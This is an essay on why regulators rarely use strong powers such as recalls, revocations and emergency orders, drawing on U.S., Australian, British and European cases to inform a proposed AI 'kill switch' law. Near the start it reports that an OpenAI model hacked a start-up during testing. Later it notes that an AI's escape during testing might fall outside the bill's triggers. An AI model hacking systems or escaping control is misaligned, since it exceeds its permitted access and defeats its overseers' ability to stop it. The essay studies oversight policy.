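# Why strong regulatory powers go unused, and what that implies for AI emergency powers

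## What are strong regulatory powers, and when does one count as unused?

A strong regulatory power is a legal power to halt a firm's business or product, or to change the firm's structure. Fines and warnings don't count, because a firm can keep trading after either. Legislatures have given strong powers to the agencies that oversee food, medicine, banking, aviation and drinking water, but the agencies seldom use them. Since 1990, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to order the recall of a dangerous medical device. It has done so four times, and not since 1992, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Congress added a similar power over food in 2011, and the FDA used it three times in the first eight years, according to Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory*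 (2021). Grabosky and Braithwaite found much the same among Australian business regulators in *Of Manners Gentle* (1986), and called agencies with enormous powers that they hardly ever use "benign big guns".

Lawmakers now want equally strong powers over artificial intelligence. In July 2026, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. That same week, DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had hacked a technology start-up during testing. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which half of U.S. adults wanted AI development to pause, and argue that nobody has settled who would use such a switch or when its use would be justified.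 Whether anyone would use it at all is also unsettled. The record of older powers is relevant to that question, but a low count of uses is easy to misread.

### Three kinds of power

An *emergency power* lets officials respond to an urgent danger before holding the usual hearings or consultation. For example, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a city to change how it treats contaminated tap water. A *structural power* lets officials break up a firm, force it to sell part of itself, or wind it down. The Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, can make a very large bank sell assets. *Licence revocation* takes away the permission a business or person needs to operate lawfully, as when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revokes a pilot's certificate.

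The categories overlap. When an FAA revocation takes effect as soon as the holder receives it, it is also an emergency power. Product recall orders are emergency powers too, because the FDA can make a firm stop distributing a product before hearing the firm's objections.

Who decides whether to use a strong power varies a good deal. For drinking water, the decision can be made fairly low in the hierarchy. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Drinking Water Contamination in Flint, Michigan* (2016), the heads of the EPA's regional offices have been able to sign emergency orders since 1994, and headquarters handles cases that cross regions or matter nationally. The official must find that contamination "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, and that state and local authorities have not acted to protect people. Because the standard is "may present", the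 official need not wait for proof that anyone has fallen ill.

The bar for restructuring a bank is far higher. Under *Mitigation of risks to financial stability*, a section of the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors must find that a bank holding company with at least $250 billion in assets poses a "grave threat" to U.S. financial stability. At least two-thirds of the voting members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators, must then agree. If they do, the Board "shall" act under the statute, with options ranging from limiting mergers to forcing sales. The discretion over whether to act therefore lies in the finding and the vote, and the Board has no duty to act unless it makes the finding.

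To order a medical device recall, the FDA must first find a "reasonable probability" that the device would cause serious harm to health or death. It then orders the manufacturer to stop distribution and warn users, and can require the recall only after offering a hearing. The test for food is nearly the same, but the FDA must first give the firm a chance to recall the product voluntarily. If the firm refuses and the FDA issues an order, the firm can have an informal hearing within two days.

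Review of an emergency order also tends to come soon after the order is issued, rather than before. Under the aviation title of the U.S. Code (2020), a pilot who loses a certificate in an emergency has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, whether an emergency really exists, and the Board has five days to answer. Congress created this review in April 2000, and none of the 24 people who applied in its first six months won a pause in the order against them, according to AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*. That could mean either that the review offered little protection or that the FAA had judged well which cases were emergencies.

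### Four histories behind a zero

If an agency has held one of these powers for thirty years and never used it, quite different histories could explain why.

Perhaps no occasion arose. The Brennan Center for Justice's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018), which its compilers revised in 2019, lists 136 legal powers that become available when the U.S. president or Congress declares a national emergency, and 67 percent of them appear never to have seen use. One concerns an island in the Panama Canal Zone that the United States no longer controls. No president can be faulted for leaving that one alone. (The 67 percent is itself a little soft. The compilers searched a legal database for documents citing each statute, so a use that left no such document would have escaped them.)

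The threat of an order may also have been enough. Before the FDA orders a food recall, it must offer the firm a chance to recall the product voluntarily, which is in effect a formal threat. The agency made one such offer in the 2014 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* for that year. If a firm gives way after receiving this notice, the power has worked even though the count of orders stays at zero. The threat's effect is less clear for medical devices. GAO found that manufacturers almost always start a recall before the FDA has to order one, but they also fear lawsuits and lost customers, and might do the same if the power did not exist. The trade publication MedTech Dive attributes the lack of orders to a slow procedure with many steps. These explanations could all be true, and the number of orders doesn't help us choose among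 them.

A third possibility is that officials used a milder or different tool. GAO describes a manufacturer that was selling diagnostic devices without FDA approval. The FDA sent a warning letter in November 2022 asking the firm to take them off the market. In August 2023 it formally requested a recall, and the firm began one later that month without being ordered to, nine months after the letter. Other tools are not always milder. For example, before 2011 the FDA could go to court to have contaminated food removed, and a count of recall orders would miss every such case.

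Finally, an occasion to use a power may have arisen and nobody acted. In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, whose water system had nearly 100,000 customers, began drawing its drinking water from the Flint River without the treatment that keeps lead pipes from corroding. By June 2015 the EPA's regional office knew that lead in the system had reached 6 parts per billion, above the level of 5 at which the rules require corrosion control, and had learned from the state that no such control was in place. It also knew that at least four homes had lead above 15 parts per billion, the level at which a utility must take action, and that neither the state nor the city had told residents of the risk. The EPA Office of Inspector General applied the two-part legal test to these facts and concluded that the region could have issued an emergency order that month. The region issued the order on 21 January 2016,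 about seven months later, after the city had gone back to buying treated water from Detroit.

Only this last history is plainly a failure, and even here the officials involved did not see it that way. The regional office believed that the state's own activity legally barred the EPA from stepping in. Under EPA guidance from 1991, however, the agency should proceed when state action is too weak or too slow. The region therefore saw no lawful occasion to act in Flint, while the Inspector General found that officials had let one pass. Anyone who classifies cases of non-use has to take a position on disputes like this.

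Even the more innocent reasons for not using a power, such as voluntary compliance, can hide failures. Jarmon (2018), testifying to Congress about an inspector general's review of food recalls, reported that the FDA could not always ensure that firms began recalls promptly. A recall still counts as voluntary compliance if it starts weeks late, while people keep eating the product.

A *dormant power* is one that goes unused for a long period despite occasions that would have justified using it. If no such occasion arose, the power is not dormant, even after thirty years without use.

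### The missing denominator

Calling a power dormant therefore requires knowing both how often officials used it and how often they lawfully could have. For example, two hypothetical agencies might each have used their strongest power twice in 30 years, but Agency A had 3 occasions to use it and Agency B had 200. Agency A would have acted on 67 percent of its occasions and Agency B on 1 percent, which would make B look timid.

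Suppose, though, that someone also finds out how every occasion ended.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions in 30 years | 3 | 200 |
| Agency used the strong power | 2 | 2 |
| Firm withdrew the product under threat of an order | 0 | 180 |
| Agency solved the problem with another tool | 0 | 13 |
| Nobody acted | 1 | 5 |

B left a danger running on 2.5 percent of its occasions, and A did so on a third of its own. B's record now looks better, although it left more dangers running in total, and A's rate is based on so few cases that one more or one fewer would change it greatly. Each new column of information changes the conclusion, and for most real agencies the public has only the second row of the table.

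Cases in which regulators did not act are missing from the record largely because no one has to write them down. *Priority Setting as the Blind Spot of Administrative Law Enforcement* (Brook and Cseres, 2024) examines how competition authorities in Europe choose their cases. No regulator can pursue every breach, yet many have no duty to publish or give reasons for what they drop. Courts mostly review the cases that an agency did pursue. Scholars also concentrate on formal action, although Brook and Cseres cite an estimate that inaction and informal action make up about 90 percent of what regulators do. That figure goes back at least to a 1969 book and is best treated as a rough order of magnitude. Some European authorities have to investigate every potential infringement, and they presumably keep fuller records.

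American food law is a rare attempt to count the occasions when a regulator could have used a power. Each year the FDA must tell Congress how many firms it formally offered the chance to recall a food, how many refused, and how many recalls it then ordered. For the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* records none of these. The count leaves out cases that are resolved before the agency sends a formal letter, such as when a firm pulls a contaminated product after a telephone call from an inspector.

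GAO's data give a rough estimate of how often the FDA could have ordered a medical device recall. Manufacturers carried out 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary. The FDA placed 350 in its most serious class, which it reserves for devices with a "reasonable probability" of causing serious harm or death. The legal test for a compulsory order uses almost the same words. By this measure, the FDA had roughly 350 occasions in five years to order a recall and issued no orders. But the count leaves out dangerous devices that nobody recalled, and those are the cases that would reveal a failure to act.

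What counts as an occasion to use a power also depends on how the legislature words the conditions for using it. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes "structured testing" from the incidents that allow an order, so an AI system's escape during a test might not count.

### Needless orders and missed dangers

An official facing a possible danger can make two errors. One is a *needless order*, which stops something safe, and the other is a *missed danger*, which leaves something harmful running. A needless order hurts the firm and the customers and workers who relied on it, while a missed danger hurts whoever is exposed to the hazard. Because the official has to choose before the facts are in, no rule removes both errors, and a rule that makes one rarer will usually make the other more common. Congress chose between these errors when it worded the tests. It accepted some needless orders about drinking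 water in return for fewer poisonings when it required only that something "may present" an endangerment. It accepted a greater risk of leaving a dangerous bank intact when it required a "grave threat" and a two-thirds vote.

A high rate of use therefore does not prove good judgement. In 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused the money. Unlawful crossings were then near a 40-year low, as Goitein (2025) notes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, and Trump said of the decision, "I didn't need to do this." Goitein, a long-standing critic of these powers, counts nine further declarations in the first eight months of Trump's second term and argues that none of them responded to a real emergency. That verdict is open to dispute for some of the nine, but the 2019 declaration is harder to defend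 because Trump himself conceded that nothing urgent required it. Yet a simple count of uses would treat the border declaration and the Flint order as equal.

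## How often do regulators use their strongest powers?

The broadest count of how regulators use strong powers comes from Australia, where in 1984 the criminologists Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite interviewed senior officers at 96 agencies for *Of Manners Gentle*. The agencies included most of the country's important business regulators, among them the central bank, the tax office and several states' mine inspectors. Most of the agencies could seriously damage a business, but few did so often. Later counts are narrower, usually covering one power or type of power, and most show the same reluctance.

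### What 96 agencies reported

Grabosky and Braithwaite approached 101 agencies and completed usable interviews at 96. They sent each agency the questions about six weeks ahead so that staff could look up the answers. Both attended the interviews, which usually lasted two or three hours, and they encouraged officials to have the tape recorder switched off for sensitive topics. Three agencies refused outright. Two were Queensland's air and water pollution councils, whose minister had told them not to take part.

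The agencies had strong powers. About 77 percent could inspect private premises without a warrant, which the police could not do, and 57 percent could demand company records even if the records were incriminating. Some agency executives were embarrassed to hold such powers. The paper's figures on sanctions show how little the agencies used them.

| Power | Agencies that held it | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
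| Suspend or cancel a licence | 75 | 25 had never done so |
| Stop production or close a workplace | 51 | Infrequent |
| Seek a court injunction | Not counted | 22 had ever done so |
| Seize goods or equipment | Not counted | 28 had ever done so |
| Prosecute | 95 | About a third had brought no case in three years |

Roughly a third of the agencies that could act against a licence had never done so. The paper reports that 75 agencies had effective access to this power and 17 did not, although subtracting those 17 from the total should leave 79. Missing answers might account for the other four, and the share is roughly a third whether 75 or 79 is used.

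Even the agencies that had used these powers did not use them often. They acted most often against tax agents, who lost nine registrations in 1983 and seven in 1984. Grabosky and Braithwaite found it understandable that cancellation was rare, since it can end a person's livelihood, but they were more puzzled that agencies so rarely suspended licences for short periods. The law was part of the reason at the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, which could not take a station off the air even briefly without full revocation hearings. The Tribunal had never revoked or suspended a licence for a breach of its programme standards. Its toughest penalties had been to renew five radio licences for one year instead of three and to shorten one television licence by six months.

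Day to day, inspectors relied on persuasion and repeat visits. Officials at 78 agencies said that education and persuasion were more important functions than law enforcement, while those at only 15 put law enforcement first. Of the 87 agencies that completed a questionnaire, 58 percent agreed at least mildly that a large number of prosecutions shows an agency is failing. Yet 64 percent agreed that many companies would ignore their standards if the agency could not impose penalties. Officials evidently believed that a power could influence companies without being used, but we can't tell from these answers whether they were right.

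All of this evidence is self-reported. Allars, reviewing *Of Manners Gentle* in the *Sydney Law Review* in 1988, pointed out that people may unintentionally shade their answers, and that six weeks' notice gave agencies time to prepare an official answer. She contrasted the method with Keith Hawkins's study of British water authorities, in which he followed field staff on their rounds. But she accepted that nobody could have covered a whole country that way, and noted that the British case studies had found the same preference for persuasion. Some answers also deserve more trust than others. A senior officer could easily misjudge how often inspectors shut down machines, but would probably know whether the agency had ever cancelled a licence, at least within living memory.

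The figure for political interference is the hardest to check. Officials at 26 agencies described such interference in enforcement, mostly off the record. Some said ministers had ordered staff to drop a case, apparently as a favour. The figure counts agencies where officials reported interference, so it doesn't show how many cases ministers stopped, or whether those cases would have ended in a closure or a small fine.

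### The benign big guns

To sort the agencies into types, Grabosky and Braithwaite scored each one on 39 variables, such as whether it had ever seized assets and how much it valued co-operation with industry. A computer program paired the agencies with the most similar scores, then merged the pairs into larger and larger groups. Grabosky and Braithwaite settled on seven groups.

| Group | Agencies | Typical approach |
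|---|---|---|
| Conciliators | 9 | Bring the parties to a dispute together |
| Benign big guns | 17 | Hold enormous powers and hardly ever use them |
| Diagnostic inspectorates | 11 | Send qualified inspectors to give technical advice |
| Detached token enforcers | 9 | Keep industry at a distance but enforce little |
| Detached modest enforcers | 7 | Keep their distance, follow the rulebook, prosecute more |
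| Token enforcers | 25 | Prosecute fairly steadily for very small fines |
| Modest enforcers | 18 | Make the most use of prosecution, closures and suspensions |

The authors called even their toughest group "modest". For more than half of the agencies that prosecuted, the average fine was less than 200 Australian dollars.

The Reserve Bank of Australia is the clearest example of a "benign big gun", a regulator with strong powers that it rarely uses. It could take over a commercial bank or seize its gold, but it governed by making its wishes known. The group also includes the oil and gas regulators in Victoria and Western Australia, which could shut down a rig, and the Broadcasting Tribunal, whose approach a lawyer for a consumers' association described as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

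The benign big guns are probably a real type, but the boundary of this group of 17 agencies is loose. One of the 39 variables recorded whether an agency had enormous financial powers that it threatened to use and never did, so the authors had partly built the group into the analysis before they ran it. They also admitted that about a third of its members, including the Patents Office and a food inspectorate in the Northern Territory, made little theoretical sense there. However, six different versions of the analysis produced broadly the same types, and the benign big guns stood out most clearly when the authors added variables on legal powers. The number of agencies with an unused strong power must be higher than 17, because 25 had never used their licensing powers.

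### Which agencies enforced more

Grabosky and Braithwaite also tried to explain why some agencies were tougher than others. They measured toughness by the number of convictions each agency won in the three years to July 1984. A conviction usually led only to a fine, but revocations and injunctions were too rare to analyse separately, and agencies that used them also tended to prosecute more. The results therefore describe general toughness and are only indirect evidence about closures and revocations.

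Most of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected agencies with greater legal powers to enforce more, but found no good evidence that they did. Newer agencies were no tougher than older ones, and centralised agencies were no tougher than those that left decisions to field staff. A history of political intervention did not predict fewer convictions either. This is evidence against using the 26 agencies' accounts of intervention to explain gentle enforcement in general, although intervention could still have decided particular cases.

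Greater social distance between the regulator and the firm predicted more convictions. The idea comes from the sociologist Donald Black, who argued that people turn to formal law more readily against strangers than against those they know. None of the nine agencies that oversaw 50 companies or fewer had prosecuted anyone, whereas agencies that oversaw more than 1,000 had a median of 30.5 convictions. Agencies where the same inspectors kept returning to the same firms had a median of 0.5 convictions, compared with 15 at other agencies.

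The size of the companies mattered even more. Agencies with more staff win more convictions, so the figures here are per 100 employees. The 16 agencies that dealt mainly with large companies had a median of 0.2 convictions, compared with 33 for the other agencies. With those 16 excluded, regular contact between inspectors and firms lost almost all its apparent effect. The median was 35.5 where inspectors knew the firms and 37 where they did not. Agencies that oversaw few companies still tended to win fewer convictions.

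These two explanations are hard to separate because all 16 agencies that regulated mainly large companies also had inspectors in regular contact with them. The Reserve Bank may have avoided prosecuting banks because they were powerful, or because its officers knew the bankers well and could simply ask for what they wanted. The study gives some weight to both explanations. Unused power was also closely associated with company size. In the study's lists of agencies, eight of the 17 benign big guns regulated mainly large companies, compared with eight of the other 79 agencies.

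A more innocent explanation is that large companies break the law less. Sixty percent of the officials believed large firms were more likely to comply, and only 3 percent believed small firms were. The authors had no data on actual compliance, so they could not test this. They found one agency, the Trade Practices Commission, that deliberately pursued big business. It had recently lost a case against Australia's largest transport companies, and decided not to appeal when it faced legal costs larger than its annual budget.

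A survey of regulatory agencies did not clearly support blaming gentle enforcement on "capture", in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. Agencies that recruited inspectors from industry won fewer convictions, but the difference disappeared after accounting for agency size. Allars doubted that a survey could settle the matter, since the researchers had not interviewed the regulated firms or watched inspectors at work.

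The study's largest gap is that it did not count how often regulators had occasion to use their powers. Grabosky and Braithwaite thought this unnecessary because every agency faced more offences than it could pursue. They cited a survey in which 32 percent of petrol pumps in the Australian Capital Territory gave short measure. That reasoning works for small offences, where an agency with no prosecutions has clearly chosen not to prosecute, but much less well for taking over a bank, since years may pass without a bank that needs it. The study can therefore show that many kinds of regulator seldom used their strong powers, but not how many of those powers lay dormant when there was occasion to use them. It also covers only one country at one time. Australian companies were less inclined than American ones to fight regulators in court, so persuasion may have worked better in Australia.

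### Food recalls in the United States

Sources disagree about how many times the FDA has used its power to order food recalls. Food Safety News' *FDA puts its mandatory recall cards on the table face up* (2018) lists three compulsory recalls, in 2013, 2014 and 2018, but the FDA told Congress that the 2018 order was its first. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Response to a Raw Dairy Toxic E. coli Outbreak* (2026) also counts only one order. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two earlier firms recalled their products after the formal letter that precedes an order. If so, the FDA has begun the compulsory process at least three times and completed it once. The 2018 order covered capsules of kratom, a plant product, after samples from the manufacturer tested positive for *Salmonella*.

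The FDA's single recall order in fifteen years may not be a sign of neglect, because few firms refuse a voluntary recall. Steven Mandernach, who heads an association of food and drug officials, told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that firms had refused a recall in the face of a critical threat about as rarely as the FDA had ordered one (Henderson 2026, *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends*). If he is right, the FDA had until recently used its power on a large share of the few occasions when it lawfully could. But his estimate is informal and leaves out firms that agree to a recall and then carry it out slowly.

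Two refusals in 2026 do not fit that picture well. In March, federal agencies linked an outbreak of *E. coli* to Raw Farm, a Californian producer of unpasteurised milk and cheese. Nine people had fallen ill, most of them children under five, and three had gone to hospital. The company refused for several weeks to recall its cheddar, then did so "under protest" on 2 April, without an order from the FDA. In October, a maker of cat food refused a recall after its product tested positive for *Salmonella* and two cats fell ill. The FDA responded with a public warning, according to Food Safety News' *FDA issues another warning against Darwin's pet food* (2026). The recall power covers serious harm to animals as well as people, so the pet food may have qualified for an order.

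Whether Raw Farm was a missed danger is debatable. Investigators interviewed eight patients, of whom seven had consumed the company's dairy products and one had drunk raw milk but could not remember the brand. But the company pointed to 14,000 negative tests of its own. The FDA tested 19 cheese samples and found the bacterium in one, but that strain matched a different outbreak, and the cheese had never reached a shop. The last known illness began on 20 February, more than three weeks before the agencies announced their investigation. An official could have doubted that the evidence met the legal standard, or expected the company to give in.

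The FDA gave no reason for holding back, so outsiders can't tell whether it was being cautious or favouring the company. Members of Congress asked whether the health secretary's public support for the company's products had influenced the decision, which Mandernach called "unusual".

### British regulators since 2010

Counts across many agencies are scarce after 2015. *Protecting All We Care About* (Kirby and Godwin, 2024), a British compilation of official reports, journalism and data on penalties, is the nearest equivalent to the Australian survey. Its publisher, Good Jobs First, campaigns for stronger enforcement. Most of its figures concern fines and prosecutions, but a few bear on strong powers. English authorities barred only 10 landlords from letting property between 2016 and 2021. Over roughly the second half of that period, half of the councils in England and Wales prosecuted no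 landlords or letting agents, despite more than 314,000 complaints. A complaint is not proof of an offence, and even a proven offence might not justify a ban, so these figures can't be read as a rate, but they suggest that there were plenty of cases to investigate.

By contrast, the Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority, which licenses businesses that supply workers to farms and other high-risk industries, seems to have used its strongest power routinely. By 2024 it had revoked 349 licences, although revocations had fallen steeply since 2021. Most of these labour suppliers are probably small. If so, the contrast with Australia's gentle treatment of banks and oil companies is what we would expect from the earlier study.

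Kirby and Godwin also found that enforcement actions by the Environment Agency, England's pollution regulator, fell by 88 percent between 2010 and 2023. They blame budget cuts, which averaged 41 percent across major British regulators between 2009 and 2019. The timing fits, but they do not show how much pollution there was to act on, or separate the effect of budget cuts from that of policy changes. Whatever the cause, a survey of the agency's enforcement would have given very different results in 2010 than in 2023.

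### Presidential emergency powers

The Brennan Center found that about two-thirds of U.S. national-emergency powers had apparently never been used. Goitein (2024) told the Senate in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* that this was still true five years later. Some of these powers reach private business directly, while others concern troops or public money. Part of the reason they go unused is legal, since 13 of the 136 powers are available only if Congress itself declares the emergency.

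The declarations themselves were common. Presidents issued 79 in the 46 years before Goitein's testimony, but 72 of them served mainly to impose economic sanctions on foreign governments, groups or individuals. The other seven amounted to about one every six or seven years, and most responded to sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hurricane Katrina and the Covid-19 pandemic. An average rate of use across all the emergency powers would therefore be misleading, because presidents used one as an ordinary tool of foreign policy and never used dozens of others.

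The count also went out of date quickly. The Associated Press' *The 911 presidency* (2025) reports that by June 2025, less than five months into Donald Trump's second term, 30 of his 150 executive orders had cited some kind of emergency power. Earlier presidents had mostly held back even though the statute did little to restrain them, so their record was a poor guide to how a less reluctant president would use the same powers.

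## Can a power work without being used?

A company that expects to lose its licence if it disobeys may never disobey, in which case the regulator never has to revoke the licence. Many of the Australian officials surveyed in 1984 seem to have believed something like this. Braithwaite built a theory on the idea in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), proposing that persuasion works best when an agency holds a very severe sanction and a range of milder ones beneath it. He and the legal scholar Ian Ayres set out the argument at length in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in a chapter named after the "benign big guns" of the Australian survey.

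Braithwaite put the theory forward tentatively. He acknowledged that the survey could not show whether agencies with enormous powers achieved more than the others.

### Why start with persuasion

Part of the theory comes from the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains in any single round by taking advantage of the other, but if both do it, both end up worse off than if they had co-operated. The firm can comply or evade, and the regulator can be flexible or enforce the rules strictly. Scholz argued that the regulator often does best with "tit-for-tat", which means staying flexible while the firm complies, enforcing strictly as soon as it cheats, and becoming flexible again once it complies. A firm can then exploit the regulator only once if it keeps cheating, and it can regain the benefits of co-operation by reforming.

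Braithwaite gave the same advice, based on interviews and observation in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He thought most companies obey most laws simply because they are laws, although the same executive may be public-spirited one month and think only of profit the next. Profit-minded firms will exploit a regulator who only persuades, but routine punishment makes willing firms resentful, and they look for loopholes.

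The threat of punishment can also work through people inside the firm. Braithwaite saw safety directors at coal mines take an inspector aside to say that head office had refused to pay for some improvement, but would pay if the inspector insisted. An inspector with the power to punish can settle such a dispute between managers by insisting, and no sanction appears in the record.

### Graduated sanctions

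Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a series of steps they call an enforcement pyramid. An inspector who finds an unguarded machine, for example, would first explain the problem and ask the owner to fix it. If the owner does nothing, the agency sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary closure or licence suspension, and finally the permanent loss of the licence. The agency moves up only when the previous step has failed, and moves back down when the firm complies. They draw the steps as a pyramid because most enforcement should happen at the bottom. They note that different industries need different steps, and that this set would not suit banking.

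The middle steps matter because an agency without them has little to threaten offenders with. If its only real power is to take away a licence, using it will be "politically impossible and morally unacceptable" for all but the most extraordinary offences. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal was close to this position because it could not easily suspend a station. A very strict law can therefore lead to less regulation than a milder one.

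Taking milder steps first also makes it easier for an agency to take severe ones. In Drahos's collection *Regulatory Theory* (2017), Braithwaite describes an inspector who imposes no penalty for an offence but tells the manager she will have to refer the company to the prosecutions unit if she finds it has slipped again. A manager who has accepted this warning will probably regard a later prosecution as fair. Politicians and journalists probably would too, so the agency would face less criticism for prosecuting.

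Some firms, however, do not respond to threats. Nursing home regulators told Braithwaite about owners who resented instructions so much that they let the state close their homes rather than give in. Other firms cannot comply. If the managers of a nuclear plant lack the engineering knowledge to run it safely, a fine will not give them that knowledge. The regulator then has to use its strongest power, because only taking the firm out of the business removes the danger.

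### When a threat is large enough

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence its modern form in 1968. In its simplest version, a firm complies when

q × L ≥ c

where q is the chance that the regulator uses the power, as the firm sees it, L is what the firm would lose, and c is the cost of complying. Suppose that complying would cost a company $50 million and that closure would cost it $2 billion. Then q must be at least 50 ÷ 2,000, or 2.5 percent. If the worst sanction were a fine of $100 million, q would have to be at least 50 percent. This is why a severe power can, in principle, work with so little use.

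Even 2.5 percent may be harder to reach than it looks, because three things must happen before the firm suffers the loss. If the firm sees a 25 percent chance that officials discover the breach, a 20 percent chance that they then order closure, and a 50 percent chance that the order survives an appeal, q is 2.5 percent. Slightly more doubt about any of the three would make defiance the cheaper choice. A formal warning removes the first doubt, because the firm then knows that officials have found the breach.

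The cost of complying also differs between firms, so the same threat will work on only some of them. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe a model in which a firm's record affects how the regulator treats it next. Firms with low compliance costs always comply, those with high costs never do, and those in between move in and out of compliance depending on recent inspections.

A penalty can be too small to deter a firm even if it is certain. Brook (2023), in *Do EU and U.K. Antitrust "Bite"?*, cites an estimate that in 67 percent of cartel cases the firms' illegal gains exceeded the European Union's maximum fine, which is 10 percent of worldwide turnover. (A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors, for example to fix prices.) For those firms L was smaller than c, although lawsuits from customers might have added to the loss. Closure is a large enough loss for most firms, but a company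 worth $40 million would still have little reason to spend $50 million to stay open.

### When a threat is believable

The company also has to believe that the regulator would act. A regulator that weighs the consequences will use a power only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The drawbacks include staff time, litigation, political trouble and the *bystander cost*, which is the harm to customers, workers and others who did nothing wrong. A *credible threat* is one that the regulator would find worthwhile to carry out.

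A harsher sanction can therefore deter less. In the hypothetical case below, the company can avoid both sanctions by spending $50 million on safety. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Permanent closure | One-month suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Company's loss (L) | 2,000 | 200 |
| Benefit of acting | 400 | 300 |
| Bystander cost | 900 | 60 |
| Agency's own cost | 20 | 10 |
| Would the regulator act? | No | Yes |
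| Chance the company expects (q) | 0% | 50% |
| Expected loss (q × L) | 0 | 100 |
| Company's cheaper choice | Defy | Comply |

Closure would cost the company ten times as much as suspension, but the company takes only the threat of suspension seriously because it can see that the regulator would do more harm than good by closing it. Harm to bystanders, rather than severity itself, makes the threat of closure hard to believe. Banning the chief executive from the industry, for instance, could be very severe for that person and do little harm to customers.

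The result also depends on how dangerous the company is. If leaving the plant open might kill hundreds of people, the benefit of closing it could easily exceed $920 million, and the threat of closure would become believable again. Closing one firm also influences others that are watching. An agency that oversees a thousand small firms can therefore gain a good deal from closing one of them, whereas a central bank that supervises four large banks has fewer other firms to influence and could harm far more people outside the bank it closes.

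In practice companies cannot see the regulator's calculations, so q may stay above zero even when the regulator has privately ruled out closure. Braithwaite wondered how far regulators could "bluff their way to an image of invincibility", and thought only fieldwork could answer the question. Bluffing is risky because a single company that calls the bluff can show the others that the threat was empty.

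A credible threat can also lead firms to give in to demands the law does not support. European competition law offers a mild example. Companies under investigation can offer binding commitments to change their conduct, and the European Court of Justice has accepted that these may go further than anything the European Commission could have ordered. The courts also review such commitments less strictly because the company agreed to them. A needless commitment burdens the company much the same as a needless order, but it is less likely to come before a judge.

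### Where the steps break down

Graduated sanctions work best when the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly and have time to react. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail against a profit-minded offender whom the regulator meets only once. Black (2001), in *Managing Discretion*, adds that each side must understand the other's actions. The regulator has to judge whether a firm is dishonest or merely incompetent, and the firm has to realise that a fine is a response to its own behaviour and that heavier penalties will follow. She also objects to climbing the steps in order when a breach is severe, and notes that inspectors usually don't. This objection is decisive for an emergency power, because officials who learn that tap water is poisoning people cannot work through a letter, a fine and a prosecution first. The firm or city therefore has to believe the threat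 from the beginning.

Black adds that an official cannot credibly threaten a step that only a minister or legislature can take. By the same reasoning, the Federal Reserve's power to force a large bank to sell assets gives its supervisors only a weak threat, because two-thirds of a separate council must agree to its use.

### What the tests found

Researchers have seldom tested the theory as a whole. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) measured how firms perceived an agency's reactions to them at each stage of an investigation. They found little sign that the agency was practising tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found slight evidence that firms behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. A more conciliatory approach, based on dialogue and repairing harm, had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. These results give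 the theory weak support, though they suggest that regulators have rarely tried it.

In related work on the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, Parker and Nielsen found firms that saw the regulator as a threat managed their compliance somewhat better. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair had better compliance management and better attitudes, but only a minority saw it that way. A fair regulator may make firms more law-abiding, but law-abiding firms may also have better dealings with the regulator and so think it fair.

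Braithwaite is more confident. His web page *Responsive regulation* lists several publications as evidence that the approach is effective, including a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime. But evidence that the whole approach works would not show how much of the effect comes from the severe sanction at the top and how much from the advice and inspections below it.

Research on political violence also points to limits on the theory. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* draws on findings that non-violent resistance to governments is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that a violent wing makes a peaceful movement less effective. It concludes that the "benign big gun" idea fails as a general theory of how to influence people. Closing a factory differs greatly from taking up arms, so this is only weak evidence about business regulation.

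Brook's study of competition authorities is the largest source of data, but it measures what regulators did, not how firms responded. She coded every published action against anticompetitive agreements by the European Commission and the German, Dutch and British authorities. The figures below cover May 2004, when a major reform took effect, to the end of 2021. "Contested decisions" are formal findings, reached without a deal, that a firm broke the law. In a "negotiated penalty", the firm confessed or co-operated in return for a smaller fine or none. "Soft enforcement" covers commitments, informal opinions and published warnings.

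| Authority | Contested decisions | Negotiated penalties | Soft enforcement | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 18 | 101 | 38 | 70 |
| Germany | 38 | 86 | 72 | 19 |
| Netherlands | 36 | 39 | 69 | 41 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 45 | 18 | 19 |

Contested decisions made up only 8 percent of the Commission's cases. The Commission had expected the 2004 reform to produce many more findings against firms. Instead, the yearly average, counting negotiated cases, fell from 8 in 2002–2004 to 6.5 in 2005–2021, while the EU grew from 15 members to as many as 28. The Dutch authority found no infringements in 2016, 2018 or 2019. It had openly chosen a co-operative approach, which a senior European judge criticised in 2018 as "losing its bite".

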